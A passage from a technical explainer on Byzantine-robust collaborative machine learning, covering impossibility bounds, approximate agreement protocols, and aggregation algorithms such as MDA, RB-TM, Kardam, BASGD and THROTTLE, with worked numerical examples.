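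Delay alone can also cause an error. Suppose no node lies but one of the seven may crash, and six nodes hold 0 while a slow one holds 1. The six have to finish without the seventh, and they must output 0 because it may have crashed, in which case all working nodes hold 0. If it was only slow, the mean was 1/7, so their output is off by 1/7. For seven nodes, lying alone can cause an error of 1/6 of the diameter, delay alone 1/7, and the two together 1/3.

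### Even punctual networks can't minimise the exact average

The part of the error caused by lying nodes was already known in optimisation. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, studied synchronous networks in which every node has a private convex loss. They proved that if even one node may be Byzantine, no algorithm can always minimise the average loss of the honest nodes.

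With four nodes, their example gives A the loss (x + 1)² and D the loss (x − 1)². B has the loss x² + 2 and C has x² + 3. All four follow the algorithm faithfully. Consider two cases:

- D is Byzantine and made up its loss. The honest losses are those of A, B and C, and their average is lowest at −1/3.
- A is Byzantine and made up its loss. The honest losses are those of B, C and D, and their average is lowest at 1/3.

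B and C receive the same messages in both cases, so they can't output the right answer in both. The Byzantine node misbehaves only in its choice of loss, which no other node can check.

The example also matches the bound f/h. If B outputs y, the gradient of the average honest loss is 2y + 2/3 in the first case and 2y − 2/3 in the second. For any y, at least one of these has magnitude 2/3 or more. The honest nodes' gradients differ by at most K = 2, so C must be at least 1/3, which is f/h for one Byzantine node among four.

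Su and Vaidya therefore weakened the goal to minimising a weighted average of the honest losses, with a positive weight on as many of them as possible. If f nodes are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more than h − f of the h honest losses. The four-node example proves this for f = 1. Giving A's loss a positive weight whenever A, B and C are honest would require a result below 0, but giving D's loss a positive weight whenever B, C and D are honest would require the same result to be above 0.

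For n > 3f, they also found algorithms that reach this maximum. In one, the nodes exchange gradients by a broadcast that gives every honest node the same values. Each node drops the f largest and the f smallest, then steps along the midpoint between the largest and smallest of the rest. At least h − f honest losses then have a weight of at least 1/(2(h − f)), which in the example means at least 1/4 each for two of the three honest losses. Su and Vaidya note in a later version of this work, *Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Optimization*, that this minimum weight is within a factor of two of the best possible. Their results cover models with a single parameter.

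Su and Vaidya (2018) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Distributed Optimization (Part IV)* that if a node crashes at the very start, the others can never learn its loss. A Byzantine node can also go silent, but it can introduce a loss that doesn't belong to any honest node as well. If only crashes are possible, every loss that influences the result is genuine.

### Copies of the data can remove the limit

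All these proofs depend on information that only one node has. In the second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya showed that exact minimisation becomes possible again if several nodes share each piece of information. For example, with two losses and one Byzantine node, three nodes can hold the first loss and three others the second. At least two of the three nodes holding each loss are then honest, so the nodes can take the majority value for each gradient and compute the exact average. More efficient schemes give each node a mixture of several losses and recover the separate gradients with an error-correcting code.

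The majority vote works only if the honest copies give exactly the same gradient, so all honest nodes must hold the same model. Su and Vaidya ensure this with a synchronous network and a common starting point. In an asynchronous network, keeping the models identical is again a consensus problem.

The losses can also be redundant without any copying. If all of them are strictly convex and have the same minimum, and the nodes know this, each node can find that minimum alone. Attiya and Schiller cite a result that the exact condition for deterministic optimisation with Byzantine nodes is 2f-redundancy, which roughly means that leaving out the losses of some nodes does not change where the minimum lies. Hospitals or phones with different private data rarely meet this condition, and giving each record to 2f + 1 nodes would multiply the computation and expose the data that collaborative learning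 is meant to keep private.

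## Which algorithms train models without consensus?

Most private data exist in only one place, so nodes have to accept some error and keep their models similar through averaging agreement. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors give two algorithms for this step of LEARN, both of which build on an older method for single numbers.

### Trim, average, repeat

*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) showed that deterministic nodes in an asynchronous network can bring their numbers arbitrarily close together. In each round, a node sends its number to every node and waits for n − f numbers, including its own. It drops the f smallest and the f largest, then averages some or all of the rest to get its number for the next round.

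In a simple version with six nodes and f = 1, each node averages only the smallest and largest of the remaining numbers. Suppose the honest nodes A, B, C, D and E hold 0, 2, 5, 6 and 10. F is Byzantine and sends −100 to A and +100 to E, while the scheduler delays the messages between A and E.

| Node | Numbers received | After trimming | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100, 0, 2, 5, 6 | 0, 2, 5 | 2.5 |
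| E | 2, 5, 6, 10, 100 | 5, 6, 10 | 7.5 |

The distance between A and E falls from 10 to 5. Trimming keeps every result between the lowest and highest honest numbers because each list contains at most one false number. A and E share the honest numbers 2, 5 and 6. Both lists therefore contain a number smaller than 5 and one larger, so both trimmed ranges include 5. Each average then lies between 2.5, halfway from 0 to 5, and 7.5, halfway from 5 to 10. The same argument works for any two honest nodes in any round, so the largest distance between honest nodes at least halves each round and is below 0.01 after ten rounds.

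For general f, the argument requires any two honest nodes to have at least 2f + 1 numbers in common. Two sets of n − f senders share at least n − 2f nodes, but up to f of these may be Byzantine and send different numbers to the two honest nodes. That leaves at least n − 3f common numbers, which is guaranteed to reach 2f + 1 only if n ≥ 5f + 1.

With four nodes, a Byzantine node can stop all progress. In the earlier example with A, B and C at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, D sent −100 to A and +100 to C, which left their medians at 0.9 and 1.1. Trimming a list of three numbers also leaves the median, so it gives the same results. If B hears from A and C, it keeps 1.0. All three values are then unchanged, so D and the scheduler can repeat this forever.

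### Witnesses

Approximate agreement is impossible with fewer than 3f + 1 nodes, but nearly twenty years passed before anyone found an asynchronous algorithm that works with exactly that many. Ittai Abraham, Yonatan Amit and Danny Dolev published one in 2004. It makes the nodes' lists overlap more before they trim:

1. Each node sends its number by reliable broadcast, so D can no longer give A and C different numbers.
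2. Once a node has accepted n − f numbers, it sends everyone a list of them.
3. A node counts another node as a witness once it has itself accepted every number on that node's list.
4. When a node has n − f witnesses, it trims and averages all the numbers it has accepted.

Any two honest nodes share at least f + 1 witnesses, so at least one shared witness is honest. That witness sent both nodes the same list, and both have accepted the n − f numbers on it. For the nodes to have 2f + 1 numbers in common, we now need only n − f ≥ 2f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

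In the example with four nodes, D must settle on one number, say −100. If A uses 0.9, 1.0 and −100, then C must have accepted those three as well as its own 1.1. A still ends at 0.9, but C drops −100 and 1.1 and averages 0.9 and 1.0 to get 0.95. The distance between A and C falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

### Why counting messages is not enough

Better averaging could not have closed the gap between 5f + 1 and 3f + 1. The obstacle is the same as for protocols like Ben-Or's, whose nodes move on to the next round after receiving any n − f messages. Attiya, Flam and Welch (*Brief Announcement*, 2025) call such rounds canonical and give a short proof for deterministic algorithms.

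Take five nodes with f = 1, and suppose that an algorithm of this form always finishes within K rounds. If all honest nodes start with 0 they must output 0, and if they all start with 1 they must output 1. Consider three runs:

1. A is Byzantine and D is slow. All honest nodes start with 0, so B and C output 0.
2. C is Byzantine and B is slow. All honest nodes start with 1, so A and D output 1.
3. E is Byzantine. B and C start with 0, and A and D start with 1. In every round, B and C hear from everyone except D, while A and D hear from everyone except B.

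In run 3, E sends B and C the same messages as in run 1, where it is honest, and sends A and D the same messages as in run 2. A is Byzantine in run 1 and C is Byzantine in run 2, but each sends the same messages there as it does in run 3, where both are honest. B and C therefore receive the same messages in runs 1 and 3 and output 0 in both, while A and D receive the same messages in runs 2 and 3 and output 1 in both. The honest nodes' outputs in run 3 therefore differ by 1.

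The scheduler must eventually deliver the messages it holds back, but it can wait until round K is over. So when n ≤ 5f, no algorithm with canonical rounds can guarantee that it will finish within a fixed number of rounds. The witness method avoids this limit because its nodes wait to receive the specific numbers on their witnesses' lists.

The theorem concerns the number of rounds rather than elapsed time. Attiya and colleagues rewrote reliable broadcast in canonical rounds, with empty messages wherever a node has nothing to send. While the sender's first message is delayed, the other nodes can go through any number of empty rounds, but the protocol still takes constant time when measured in units of the longest message delay. The difficulty also comes from false messages as well as delay. If nodes can only crash, canonical rounds are enough for approximate agreement whenever n > 2f.

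### Why models cannot stay inside the convex hull

Approximate agreement on vectors keeps the outputs inside the convex hull of the honest inputs. This requires at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes, where d is the dimension of the vectors and f is the maximum number of Byzantine nodes. Vaidya and Garg showed why this number grows with d in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*.

Adding a silent node to one of their examples shows why four nodes are too few in two dimensions. A, B and C hold (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), nobody has heard from D, and A has to finish without it. D may be honest but slow, and may hold (0, 0) like A. If B is Byzantine, the honest hull is then the line between A and C. If C is Byzantine instead, the hull is the line between A and B. A can't rule out either case, so its output must lie on both lines, which meet only at A's own vector. The same reasoning applies to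 B and C, so the three never get any closer.

With (d + 2)f + 1 nodes, each node receives at least (d + 1)f + 1 vectors. Tverberg's theorem guarantees that these vectors can be divided into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls all share a point. Removing any f vectors leaves at least one group complete, so the shared point is in the convex hull of the remaining vectors, no matter which vectors are Byzantine. The points with this property form the safe area, and a node can move to any of them.

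This method needs far too many nodes for machine learning, and it can also give a poor estimate of the average. Suppose a node has received 102 vectors in 100 dimensions, with f = 1. Two of them are zero, one honest and one Byzantine. The other 100 are honest and almost equal to some vector x, but each is shifted slightly along a different axis. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a construction of this kind, in which the safe area contains only the zero vector. The node would have to output zero even though 100 of the 101 honest vectors are close to x.

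### Minimum-diameter averaging

Averaging agreement lets the vectors leave the hull, so the number of nodes it needs doesn't depend on the dimension. In minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), one of the two algorithms of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, each node repeats three steps:

1. It sends its vector to all the others and waits for q vectors.
2. Among all subsets of q − f of these vectors, it finds the one with the smallest diameter.
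3. It takes the average of that subset as its new vector.

A Byzantine vector passes this filter only if it is close to honest ones. At least q − f of the received vectors are honest, so the chosen subset's diameter is never larger than the diameter of the honest vectors. Suppose a node receives 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 from honest nodes and −100 from a Byzantine one. It drops the −100 and gets the honest average, 1.0. If the Byzantine node sends 1.25 instead, the five numbers closest together are 0.9 to 1.25, so the node drops the honest 0.8 and its average rises to 1.09.

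MDA requires n ≥ 6f + 1. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors prove that it solves averaging agreement with

$$C = \frac{(2f+h-q)\,q+(q-2f)\,f}{h\,(q-f)\,\tilde\varepsilon}$$

where ε̃ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with n/f. For n = 7, f = 1 and q = 6, ε̃ is 0.2 and C is about 2.67. Halving the diameter N times takes N ln 2/ε̃ rounds, rounded up, so a reduction by a factor of about 1,000 (N = 10) takes 35 rounds with seven nodes.

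Finding the best subset is easy with seven nodes, because there are only six to compare. With 100 nodes, f = 10 and q = 90, there are about 5.7 trillion. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors offer a faster version in which each node drops the f vectors furthest from its own and averages the others. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of vectors and their length, but it requires n ≥ 7f + 1 and nodes that can rely on their own data.

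### Trimmed means with reliable broadcast

The other algorithm, RB-TM, works whenever n exceeds 3f by a fixed fraction of f. In every round, the nodes exchange vectors by reliable broadcast and wait for witnesses. Each node then takes the trimmed mean, dropping the f smallest and f largest values in each coordinate. Apart from sorting, the computing time again grows linearly with the length of the vectors.

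The proven constant for RB-TM is C = 4f/√h, which is about 1.63 for seven nodes with f = 1. In this case, RB-TM reduces the diameter by a factor of about 1,000 in only 11 rounds. Seven nodes exchange 42 messages in a round of MDA and 672 in a round of RB-TM, of which 630 are for seven reliable broadcasts and 42 for the witness lists. RB-TM needs fewer rounds than MDA but still sends about five times as many messages overall.

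For the largest possible quorum, the table compares the proven constants with the lower bound for asynchronous networks and the value for a node that trains alone.

| Nodes | Byzantine nodes | Lower bound | MDA | RB-TM | Training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | too few nodes | 2.31 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 0.99 |
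| 100 | 33 | 0.99 | too few nodes | 16.1 | 0.99 |

With four or seven nodes, neither algorithm guarantees a smaller gradient of the average loss than a node could reach alone. With one Byzantine node, MDA's guarantee becomes better than training alone at ten nodes and RB-TM's at 19. As networks grow and the share of Byzantine nodes approaches zero, MDA's constant approaches 1.5 times the lower bound. RB-TM tolerates the most Byzantine nodes, but its guarantee is better than training alone only if h is larger than about 16f². These constants are worst-case guarantees, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

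El-Mhamdi and his co-authors also measured how much the algorithms slow training down, using graphics processors that are now several generations old. They trained image classifiers with up to about 23 million parameters on ten nodes, with f = 1. The baseline was plain averaging between all nodes, which cannot tolerate any Byzantine node. When all nodes had similar data, and could therefore skip the agreement on gradients, MDA reduced updates per second by a factor of at most 1.7. The full algorithm, which handles differing data, had a slowdown almost three times as large. RB-TM was slightly more than ten times slower than the baseline, and its slowdown doubled when the data differed. Small models slowed down most, because the baseline left the network mostly idle while the agreement rounds saturated it. The researchers had not optimised their code, and their tests concentrated on speed rather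 than resistance to attacks.

### ByzSGD and the assumption of lucky deliveries

An earlier algorithm by El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and their co-authors, ByzSGD, keeps the division between servers and workers but runs several servers. It works as follows:

1. Every server sends its model to all workers.
2. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the models it receives, computes a gradient there and sends it to all servers.
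3. Each server combines the gradients by MDA and updates its model.
4. Once every T steps, the servers also exchange models, and each adopts the coordinate-wise median of those it receives.

Between these exchanges, the servers do not communicate with each other, so most steps need no more communication rounds than training with one server. ByzSGD requires at least 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers, and at least 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f Byzantine servers. It also assumes that all workers draw from the same data.

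The median exchange must bring the servers' models closer together, but it uses canonical rounds, which need more than five servers when f = 1. Suppose there are five servers, where A and B hold a parameter at 0, C and D hold it at 1, and E is Byzantine. Each server waits for four models. The scheduler lets A and B hear from A, B, C and E, and E sends them 0, so their median is 0. C and D hear from A, C, D and E, and E sends them 1, so their median is 1. The models are as far apart as before, and the scheduler can arrange every later exchange in the same way.

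El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof for ByzSGD assumes that every possible pattern of deliveries between honest servers occurs with probability at least some ρ > 0 at each step. The servers therefore eventually receive sets of models that bring their own models closer together. This assumption resembles Bracha and Toueg's fair scheduler, and it does not hold for a scheduler that chooses the deliveries itself.

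Even under favorable network conditions, ρ must be tiny. With five servers, each of the four honest ones may receive models from two or three of the other honest servers, which makes four possibilities per server and 256 patterns overall. Each pattern must have probability at least ρ, and the probabilities add up to at most 1, so ρ cannot exceed 1/256. With eight servers and f = 2, there are about 16.8 million patterns. A small ρ weakens the convergence guarantee, which applies only while the gradient is above a threshold that rises as ρ falls. Later work by the same researchers on MDA and RB-TM drops the assumption that every pattern has probability at least ρ.

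In tests, ByzSGD converged with about 32 percent overhead compared with ordinary TensorFlow, a software library for training models. A synchronous version, in which workers can check a server's reply without contacting all the other servers, reduced the throughput overhead from 28–220 percent to 24–176 percent.

### Measuring the error against what is knowable

Cambus and Melnyk's less strict measure of error depends on the vectors that a node or server received. Each subset that leaves out f of these vectors has an average, and any of these averages could be the honest average. The safest guess is therefore the centre of the smallest ball that contains them all. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the distance from its output to the honest average, divided by the radius of this ball.

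In the earlier example of a server that receives six zeros and a 1, the candidates are 0 and 1/6, so the ball has centre 1/12 and radius 1/12. Outputting the centre gives a ratio of 1. Averaging agreement requires an output of 0, which gives a ratio of 2 if the 1 is honest.

MDA outputs 0 here. Cambus and colleagues proved that one round of MDA never has a ratio above 2, and that no algorithm can do better if it must return the common vector whenever all honest vectors are equal. Stricter rules about where the output may lie make the ratio worse:

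- If each coordinate must stay within the honest range, the best known algorithms guarantee a ratio of 2√n or 2√d, whichever is smaller.
- If the output must lie in the convex hull, the best possible ratio is about 2d.

These results apply to a single server, or to a synchronous network in which the nodes first agree on the set of received vectors.

A good ratio did not always lead to good training. Cambus and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with ten clients and a server. Byzantine clients reversed the sign of their gradients. The centre of the ball has the best possible ratio, but even without an attack it needed 40,000 rounds to reach 77 percent accuracy. They compared MDA with the Box algorithm, which keeps each coordinate within a trimmed range and within the range of the candidates, and takes the midpoint. With similar data on all clients, both exceeded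 90 percent, even with three attackers. When each client had only two of the ten digits, the results were much worse:

| Attackers among ten clients | MDA | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% |
| 2 | unstable | 57% |
| 3 | did not converge | did not converge |

*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* tested ten nodes without a server, again with messages that arrived on time and data that differed only slightly between nodes. With one attacker, neither MDA nor Box trained every node's model well. Versions that replaced the mean with the geometric median reached 78 to 79 percent accuracy with one attacker and 62 to 65 percent with two. In the version that takes the geometric median of the minimum-diameter subset, the nodes' vectors may never converge, but a simple sign reversal did not trigger this problem. MDA's failure is not evidence against LEARN, because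 the nodes in these tests only agreed on gradients, while LEARN also averages the nodes' models in every iteration.

### Faster agreement on vectors

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to bring vectors together in fewer rounds or with fewer nodes. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) presents a method that keeps each node's vector inside the convex hull of the honest vectors. Each node computes its safe area and moves to the centre of the smallest ball that encloses it. In every round, the radius of the smallest ball around all the honest vectors shrinks to at most 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of its previous value. MidExtremes, the best earlier method that stays inside the hull, guarantees only that the diameter shrinks to at most 93.5 percent per round.

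Melnyk's proof requires the safe areas of all honest nodes to have a point in common. Witnesses don't ensure this, because they guarantee only that any two nodes share n − f vectors, and different pairs may share different ones. Melnyk therefore uses Gather, a protocol that adds another exchange of lists and gives all honest nodes the same core of n − f vectors. The nodes don't know which of their vectors belong to the core, and up to f of the core vectors may come from Byzantine nodes.

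The common point affects the speed. In *New Contraction Bounds for Multidimensional Asymptotic Consensus in Dynamic Networks*, Aab, Melnyk and Schmid (2026) studied changing networks without Byzantine nodes, where any two nodes are sure to hear from a common third node but larger groups are not. In high dimensions, the ball method then shrinks the radius to about 82 percent of its previous value each round. They also proved that, with at least 241 nodes and eight dimensions, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a long-run rate better than 67 percent in such networks if it ignores node identities, keeps no memory of earlier rounds and does not depend on the choice of axes.

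*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) avoids the dimension bound by replacing the convex hull with a ball. Every output must lie in the ball that has the same centre as the smallest ball containing the honest inputs and c times its radius. Each node computes the smallest ball around every large enough subset of the vectors it has received, then looks for a point that lies in all of these balls.

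In high dimensions there may be no such point. Milentijević and Schmid solve this by enlarging the balls. In a synchronous network with n > 3f, any three subsets that each leave out f vectors still share at least one vector, so any three balls share a point. They prove that if every three balls share a point, multiplying all the radii by √1.5 (about 1.22) gives all the balls a common point in any number of dimensions. The synchronous algorithm keeps its outputs within √6 (about 2.45) radii. In asynchronous networks their method requires n > 4f.

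The table shows how many rounds the asynchronous algorithms take to reduce the spread of the vectors by a factor of 1,000. The spread is the diameter for MidExtremes and MDA, and the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors for the other two.

| Algorithm | Nodes | Where outputs can lie | Spread after one round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MidExtremes | n > (d + 2)f | convex hull | 93.5% | 104 |
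| Melnyk | n > (d + 2)f | convex hull | 70.7% | 20 |
| MDA | n > 7f | within 11 radii | 80% | 31 |
| Milentijević and Schmid | n > 4f | within 6.3 radii | 96.8% | 215 |

The new algorithm tolerates more Byzantine nodes than MDA and has a tighter limit on its outputs, but it takes about seven times as many rounds, and each round includes a full Gather. Like MDA, it also requires nodes to consider every large subset of the vectors they receive, which becomes impractical in large networks.

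Both ball papers are theoretical and do not train any models, but their guarantees matter for learning because a limit on where the outputs lie also limits how far their mean can move. The honest inputs' mean is within one radius of the centre and the outputs' mean is within 6.33 radii, so the two means are at most 7.33 radii apart. The radius is at most 0.71 times the diameter, so the asynchronous algorithm of Milentijević and Schmid solves averaging agreement with C at most about 5.2. This constant does not grow with the network, unlike RB-TM's, which reaches about 11 with 24 Byzantine nodes among 100. But a node that trains alone has a C below 1, so the proof does not yet show that collaborating brings it closer to a minimum of the average loss.

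## Does a trusted central server remove the problem?

Nodes need averaging agreement because each keeps its own model. If they all trust one server that never fails, that server can keep the only model. It applies gradients in the order they arrive, which settles the order of updates without a consensus protocol.

The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem doesn't cover this network, because its proof requires that the other nodes can decide without any given node, and here no node ever has to decide without the server. Consensus becomes easy. If there are n clients, f of which may be Byzantine, and n ≥ 3f + 1, the server can wait for bits from 2f + 1 clients and announce the majority.

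All of this depends on the server being reliable. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* that state machine replication can make it so. But the replicas then need consensus to order the updates, so the impossibility result applies to them.

### What the server still doesn't know

In asynchronous SGD, the server updates the model whenever a gradient arrives and sends the new model back to the client that sent it. The other clients keep working on older versions, so their gradients are stale. If ten equally fast clients take turns, each gradient comes from a model that is nine updates old. But no client has to wait for the slowest one, as in synchronous training. In experiments with 100 clients, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, found that synchronous training took twice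 as long when the spread of the clients' speeds was twelve times as large.

The server can't tell a slow client from a silent one, or stop a fast client from sending more than its share. If nine honest clients each send one gradient a minute and a Byzantine client sends 100, the Byzantine client supplies 92 percent of all updates. It also makes the honest gradients staler, because the model changes 108 times between consecutive gradients from the same honest client. Taking the median of several gradients would normally limit the damage, but here they arrive one at a time.

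A trusted server also doesn't remove the lower bound of 2f/h on C when the clients' data differ, because the server can't determine whether an unusual gradient is false or what the missing clients would have sent. Most methods below avoid this limit by assuming that all clients draw from the same data.

### Kardam's filters

Damaskinos and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can tolerate even one Byzantine client if delays are unbounded and the server accepts any number of gradients in a row from the same client. The Byzantine client can then supply every gradient the server applies while the honest clients' gradients are delayed. They also argue that an algorithm that tolerated such a client would solve asynchronous Byzantine consensus, which is impossible. This second argument fails when the server is reliable, because consensus is then possible, but the first is sufficient to prove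 the result.

Kardam was the first asynchronous version of SGD designed to tolerate Byzantine clients. It starts with a Lipschitz filter, which uses the fact that the gradient of a smooth loss can't change much when the model barely moves. The server divides the distance between the new gradient and the last one it applied by the distance the model moved in the last update. It computes a similar ratio for each client from that client's own successive gradients, and rejects the new gradient if its ratio exceeds the (n − f)th smallest of these.

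For the loss ½θ², the gradient is θ. If the last update moved the model from 3 to 2.8, a correct new gradient of 2.8 has a ratio of 1, and a false gradient of −30 has a ratio of 165.

A second filter prevents flooding by rejecting a gradient if any f clients would then account for more than f of the last 2f + 1 accepted gradients. Those 2f + 1 gradients must all come from different clients, because a single repeat would put some group of f clients over the limit. At least f + 1 of the clients are therefore honest. The rule also limits fast honest clients, and Damaskinos and colleagues concede that clients may end up just taking turns in a shuffled order.

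Finally, Kardam multiplies each gradient by a factor that falls with its staleness. With one of the tested damping functions, a gradient that is 5 updates old keeps 37 percent of its weight and one that is 12 updates old keeps 9 percent. In a simulation where gradients averaged 12 updates old, training diverged without this damping.

Damaskinos and colleagues say that one third of the clients can be Byzantine. Their theorem requires n > 3f + 1, so tolerating one Byzantine client takes at least five clients in total. The error bound in their convergence rate contains terms that don't shrink with more training and that grow with the number of parameters.

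When Kardam's developers tested it, three of ten clients sent −10 times the true gradient, and Kardam rejected every false gradient. It did worse in later tests. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, cite a finding that Kardam also rejects most correct gradients when under attack. When Cox and colleagues ran the same kind of attack with 10 Byzantine clients among 40, Kardam's accuracy on handwritten digits was 36 percent, compared with 92 percent without an attack.

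### Assuming a maximum delay

Yang and Li's method, BASGD, collects gradients in buffers. With 15 clients and 5 buffers, for example, three clients share each buffer, which stores the average of the gradients they send. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server updates the model with the median or trimmed mean of the five averages and empties the buffers. A client that floods the server with gradients can corrupt only the buffer it is assigned to. When the server uses the median, Yang and Li recommend 2f + 1 buffers, so that f Byzantine clients can reach only a minority of them.

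The convergence proof assumes a maximum delay, counted in model updates, that the designer fixes in advance. This assumption is stricter than partial synchrony, where the bound may be unknown. Some clients may exceed the limit, but the combined number of late and Byzantine clients must be at most f.

If more clients are late, their outdated gradients help the attacker. Suppose ten clients share five buffers, two of the buffers have one Byzantine client each, and the loss is ½θ². Training started at θ = −8 and has overshot the minimum at 0 to reach θ = 1, so a fresh gradient is 1. The Byzantine clients pull their two buffers down to about −50, but the median of the five is still 1. Then the scheduler delivers an honest gradient of −8 from the start of training, and it reaches a third buffer before any other gradient does. The buffers now hold about −50, −50, −8, 1 and 1, so the median is −8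 and the next step moves the model away from the minimum.

BASGD handles silent clients with a timer. If no update happens for a set time, the server empties all the buffers and divides the clients that have responded evenly among them. Yang and Li set the timer to one second for image classification and five for text. If the silent clients were only slow, the server loses just the stored gradients. But if the network becomes so slow that the buffers never fill in time, the server keeps emptying them and the model stops changing.

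Another approach is for the server to check each gradient on arrival against its own data. Yang and Li object that storing data on the server may leak private information or break the law. These concerns are often why the data are kept on the clients.

### Assuming a limited share of false updates

Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, count Byzantine updates instead of Byzantine clients. They assume that, at every point in training, less than half of the updates so far are Byzantine, so the number of Byzantine clients matters less. In one of their experiments, 8 of 17 clients were Byzantine but sent only 30 to 40 percent of the updates.

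Their server stores the latest vector from every client. Each vector combines all the gradients the client has computed, corrected for the changes in the model since then, so its noise shrinks as the client contributes more. The server therefore weights each vector by the number of updates its client has made. It takes a weighted median, discards the vectors furthest from it until it has removed a set share of the total weight, and averages the rest.

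When the loss is convex and all clients have the same data, the expected gap to the lowest possible loss goes to zero as the number of updates T grows. The main term is proportional to √(1 + cn)/√T, where c depends on the aggregation rule and is zero if no updates are Byzantine. Long delays affect only a term that shrinks faster, as 1/T. Earlier asynchronous methods left an error that did not go to zero, even without Byzantine clients.

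The weighting helps an attacker if the assumption fails. Suppose seven honest clients have sent 10 updates each, for a total weight of 70. If three Byzantine clients send 24 each, their total weight is 72, and they can set the weighted median to any value they choose. The server can't enforce the assumption without waiting, because the scheduler may hold back every honest client. Taken literally, the assumption fails if even one of the first two updates is Byzantine.

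Dahan and Levy make two further assumptions about delay. They assume that each client's longest delay is at most a fixed multiple of its shortest, and part of the noise term in their bound grows with the square of that multiple. They also assume that delays are independent of the data. A scheduler that reads messages can violate this second assumption even if no client is Byzantine. For example, it can hold back all gradients whose noise points in one direction, so that the rest push the model in the opposite direction.

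### THROTTLE

In September 2026, Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, presented an algorithm that needs no limit on the share of Byzantine updates. THROTTLE divides training into rounds and reduces the weight of a client's repeated updates within a round. The first update counts 1/n, the second 1/φ, the third 1/φ², and so on, where φ is a chosen factor greater than 1. However many updates a client sends, its total weight in a round stays below

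$$\frac1n+\frac1\varphi+\frac1{\varphi^2}+\dots=\frac1n+\frac1{\varphi-1}$$

For ten clients and φ = 3, this cap is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

| Update in the round | Weight | Client's total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Second | 0.333 | 0.433 |
| Third | 0.111 | 0.544 |
| Fourth | 0.037 | 0.581 |
| All later ones together | 0.019 | 0.600 |

Even with the cap, a flooding client can have six times the weight of one that reports once. Three flooding clients can reach a total weight of 1.8, while seven honest clients that report once have a total of 0.7. THROTTLE therefore also shortens any repeated gradient that exceeds a set length, which limits how far a client can move the model in one round.

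A round ends when every client has reported at least once. The server then sends the current model to all clients, which drop their current work and restart from that model. The first gradients of the new round all come from the same model, so the server can combine them with a robust rule.

The rule must work on one gradient at a time, since the server doesn't wait for the others before updating. Otsuka and colleagues prove that no such rule can be robust if it uses only that gradient. If all honest clients send the same vector a, a robust rule must return a whatever the Byzantine client sends. When that client also sends a, the server must therefore leave a unchanged. The same holds for any other vector, so the rule is a plain average, which a Byzantine client can move anywhere. THROTTLE avoids this by averaging the first gradients of the previous round and limiting each new gradient to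 a fixed distance from that average.

### What the convergence bound guarantees

The theorem applies to smooth losses, convex or not, if all clients draw from the same data and no honest gradient is longer than some G. It bounds the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen point of the run. Most terms in the bound vanish as training continues. The part that stays is proportional to

$$\frac{R}{T}\left(c\,\delta\,\sigma^2+\frac{b^2G^2}{(\varphi-1)^2}\right)$$

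Here b is the number of Byzantine clients, δ is their share of all clients, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, and c depends on the robust rule. R is the number of rounds, and T, the effective number of steps, is R plus the total weight of all repeated updates.

As φ grows, repeated updates lose their influence, and the bound becomes the usual one for synchronous training with Byzantine clients. When there are no Byzantine clients and φ is close to 1, the bound nearly matches the one for ordinary asynchronous SGD. Between these two cases, the bound's second term remains even if the gradients contain no noise.

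That term is large for the experiments' values of φ, 1.1 and 1.5. With five Byzantine clients among 25 and φ = 1.5, b²/(φ − 1)² is 100. The repeated updates add at most n/(φ − 1) = 50 to each round's effective steps, so R/T is at least 1/51. The term is then at least about 2G², before multiplying by the proof's constant of 34. The theorem already assumes that no gradient is longer than G, so a bound above G² guarantees nothing for these settings. A value of φ above about 30 would bring the term below G², but a client's second update would then count for less than its first, and the algorithm would be nearly synchronous.

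### How THROTTLE performed

The evidence for small factors is experimental. Otsuka and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with five Byzantine clients (the main text gives 25 clients in total, the appendix 20). In the flooding tests, the Byzantine clients sent 33 to 94 percent of all updates. THROTTLE stayed accurate under floods that made several other methods much less accurate, including Dahan and Levy's, whose assumption these floods violate.

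THROTTLE did much worse under an attack called Empire, in which Byzantine clients send −6 times the average of the latest honest gradients. Its accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 96 percent for BASGD with momentum and 94 percent for Dahan and Levy's method. Both average over past gradients, which THROTTLE doesn't do. The researchers expect momentum to narrow the gap, but the theory for combining it with stale gradients is difficult.

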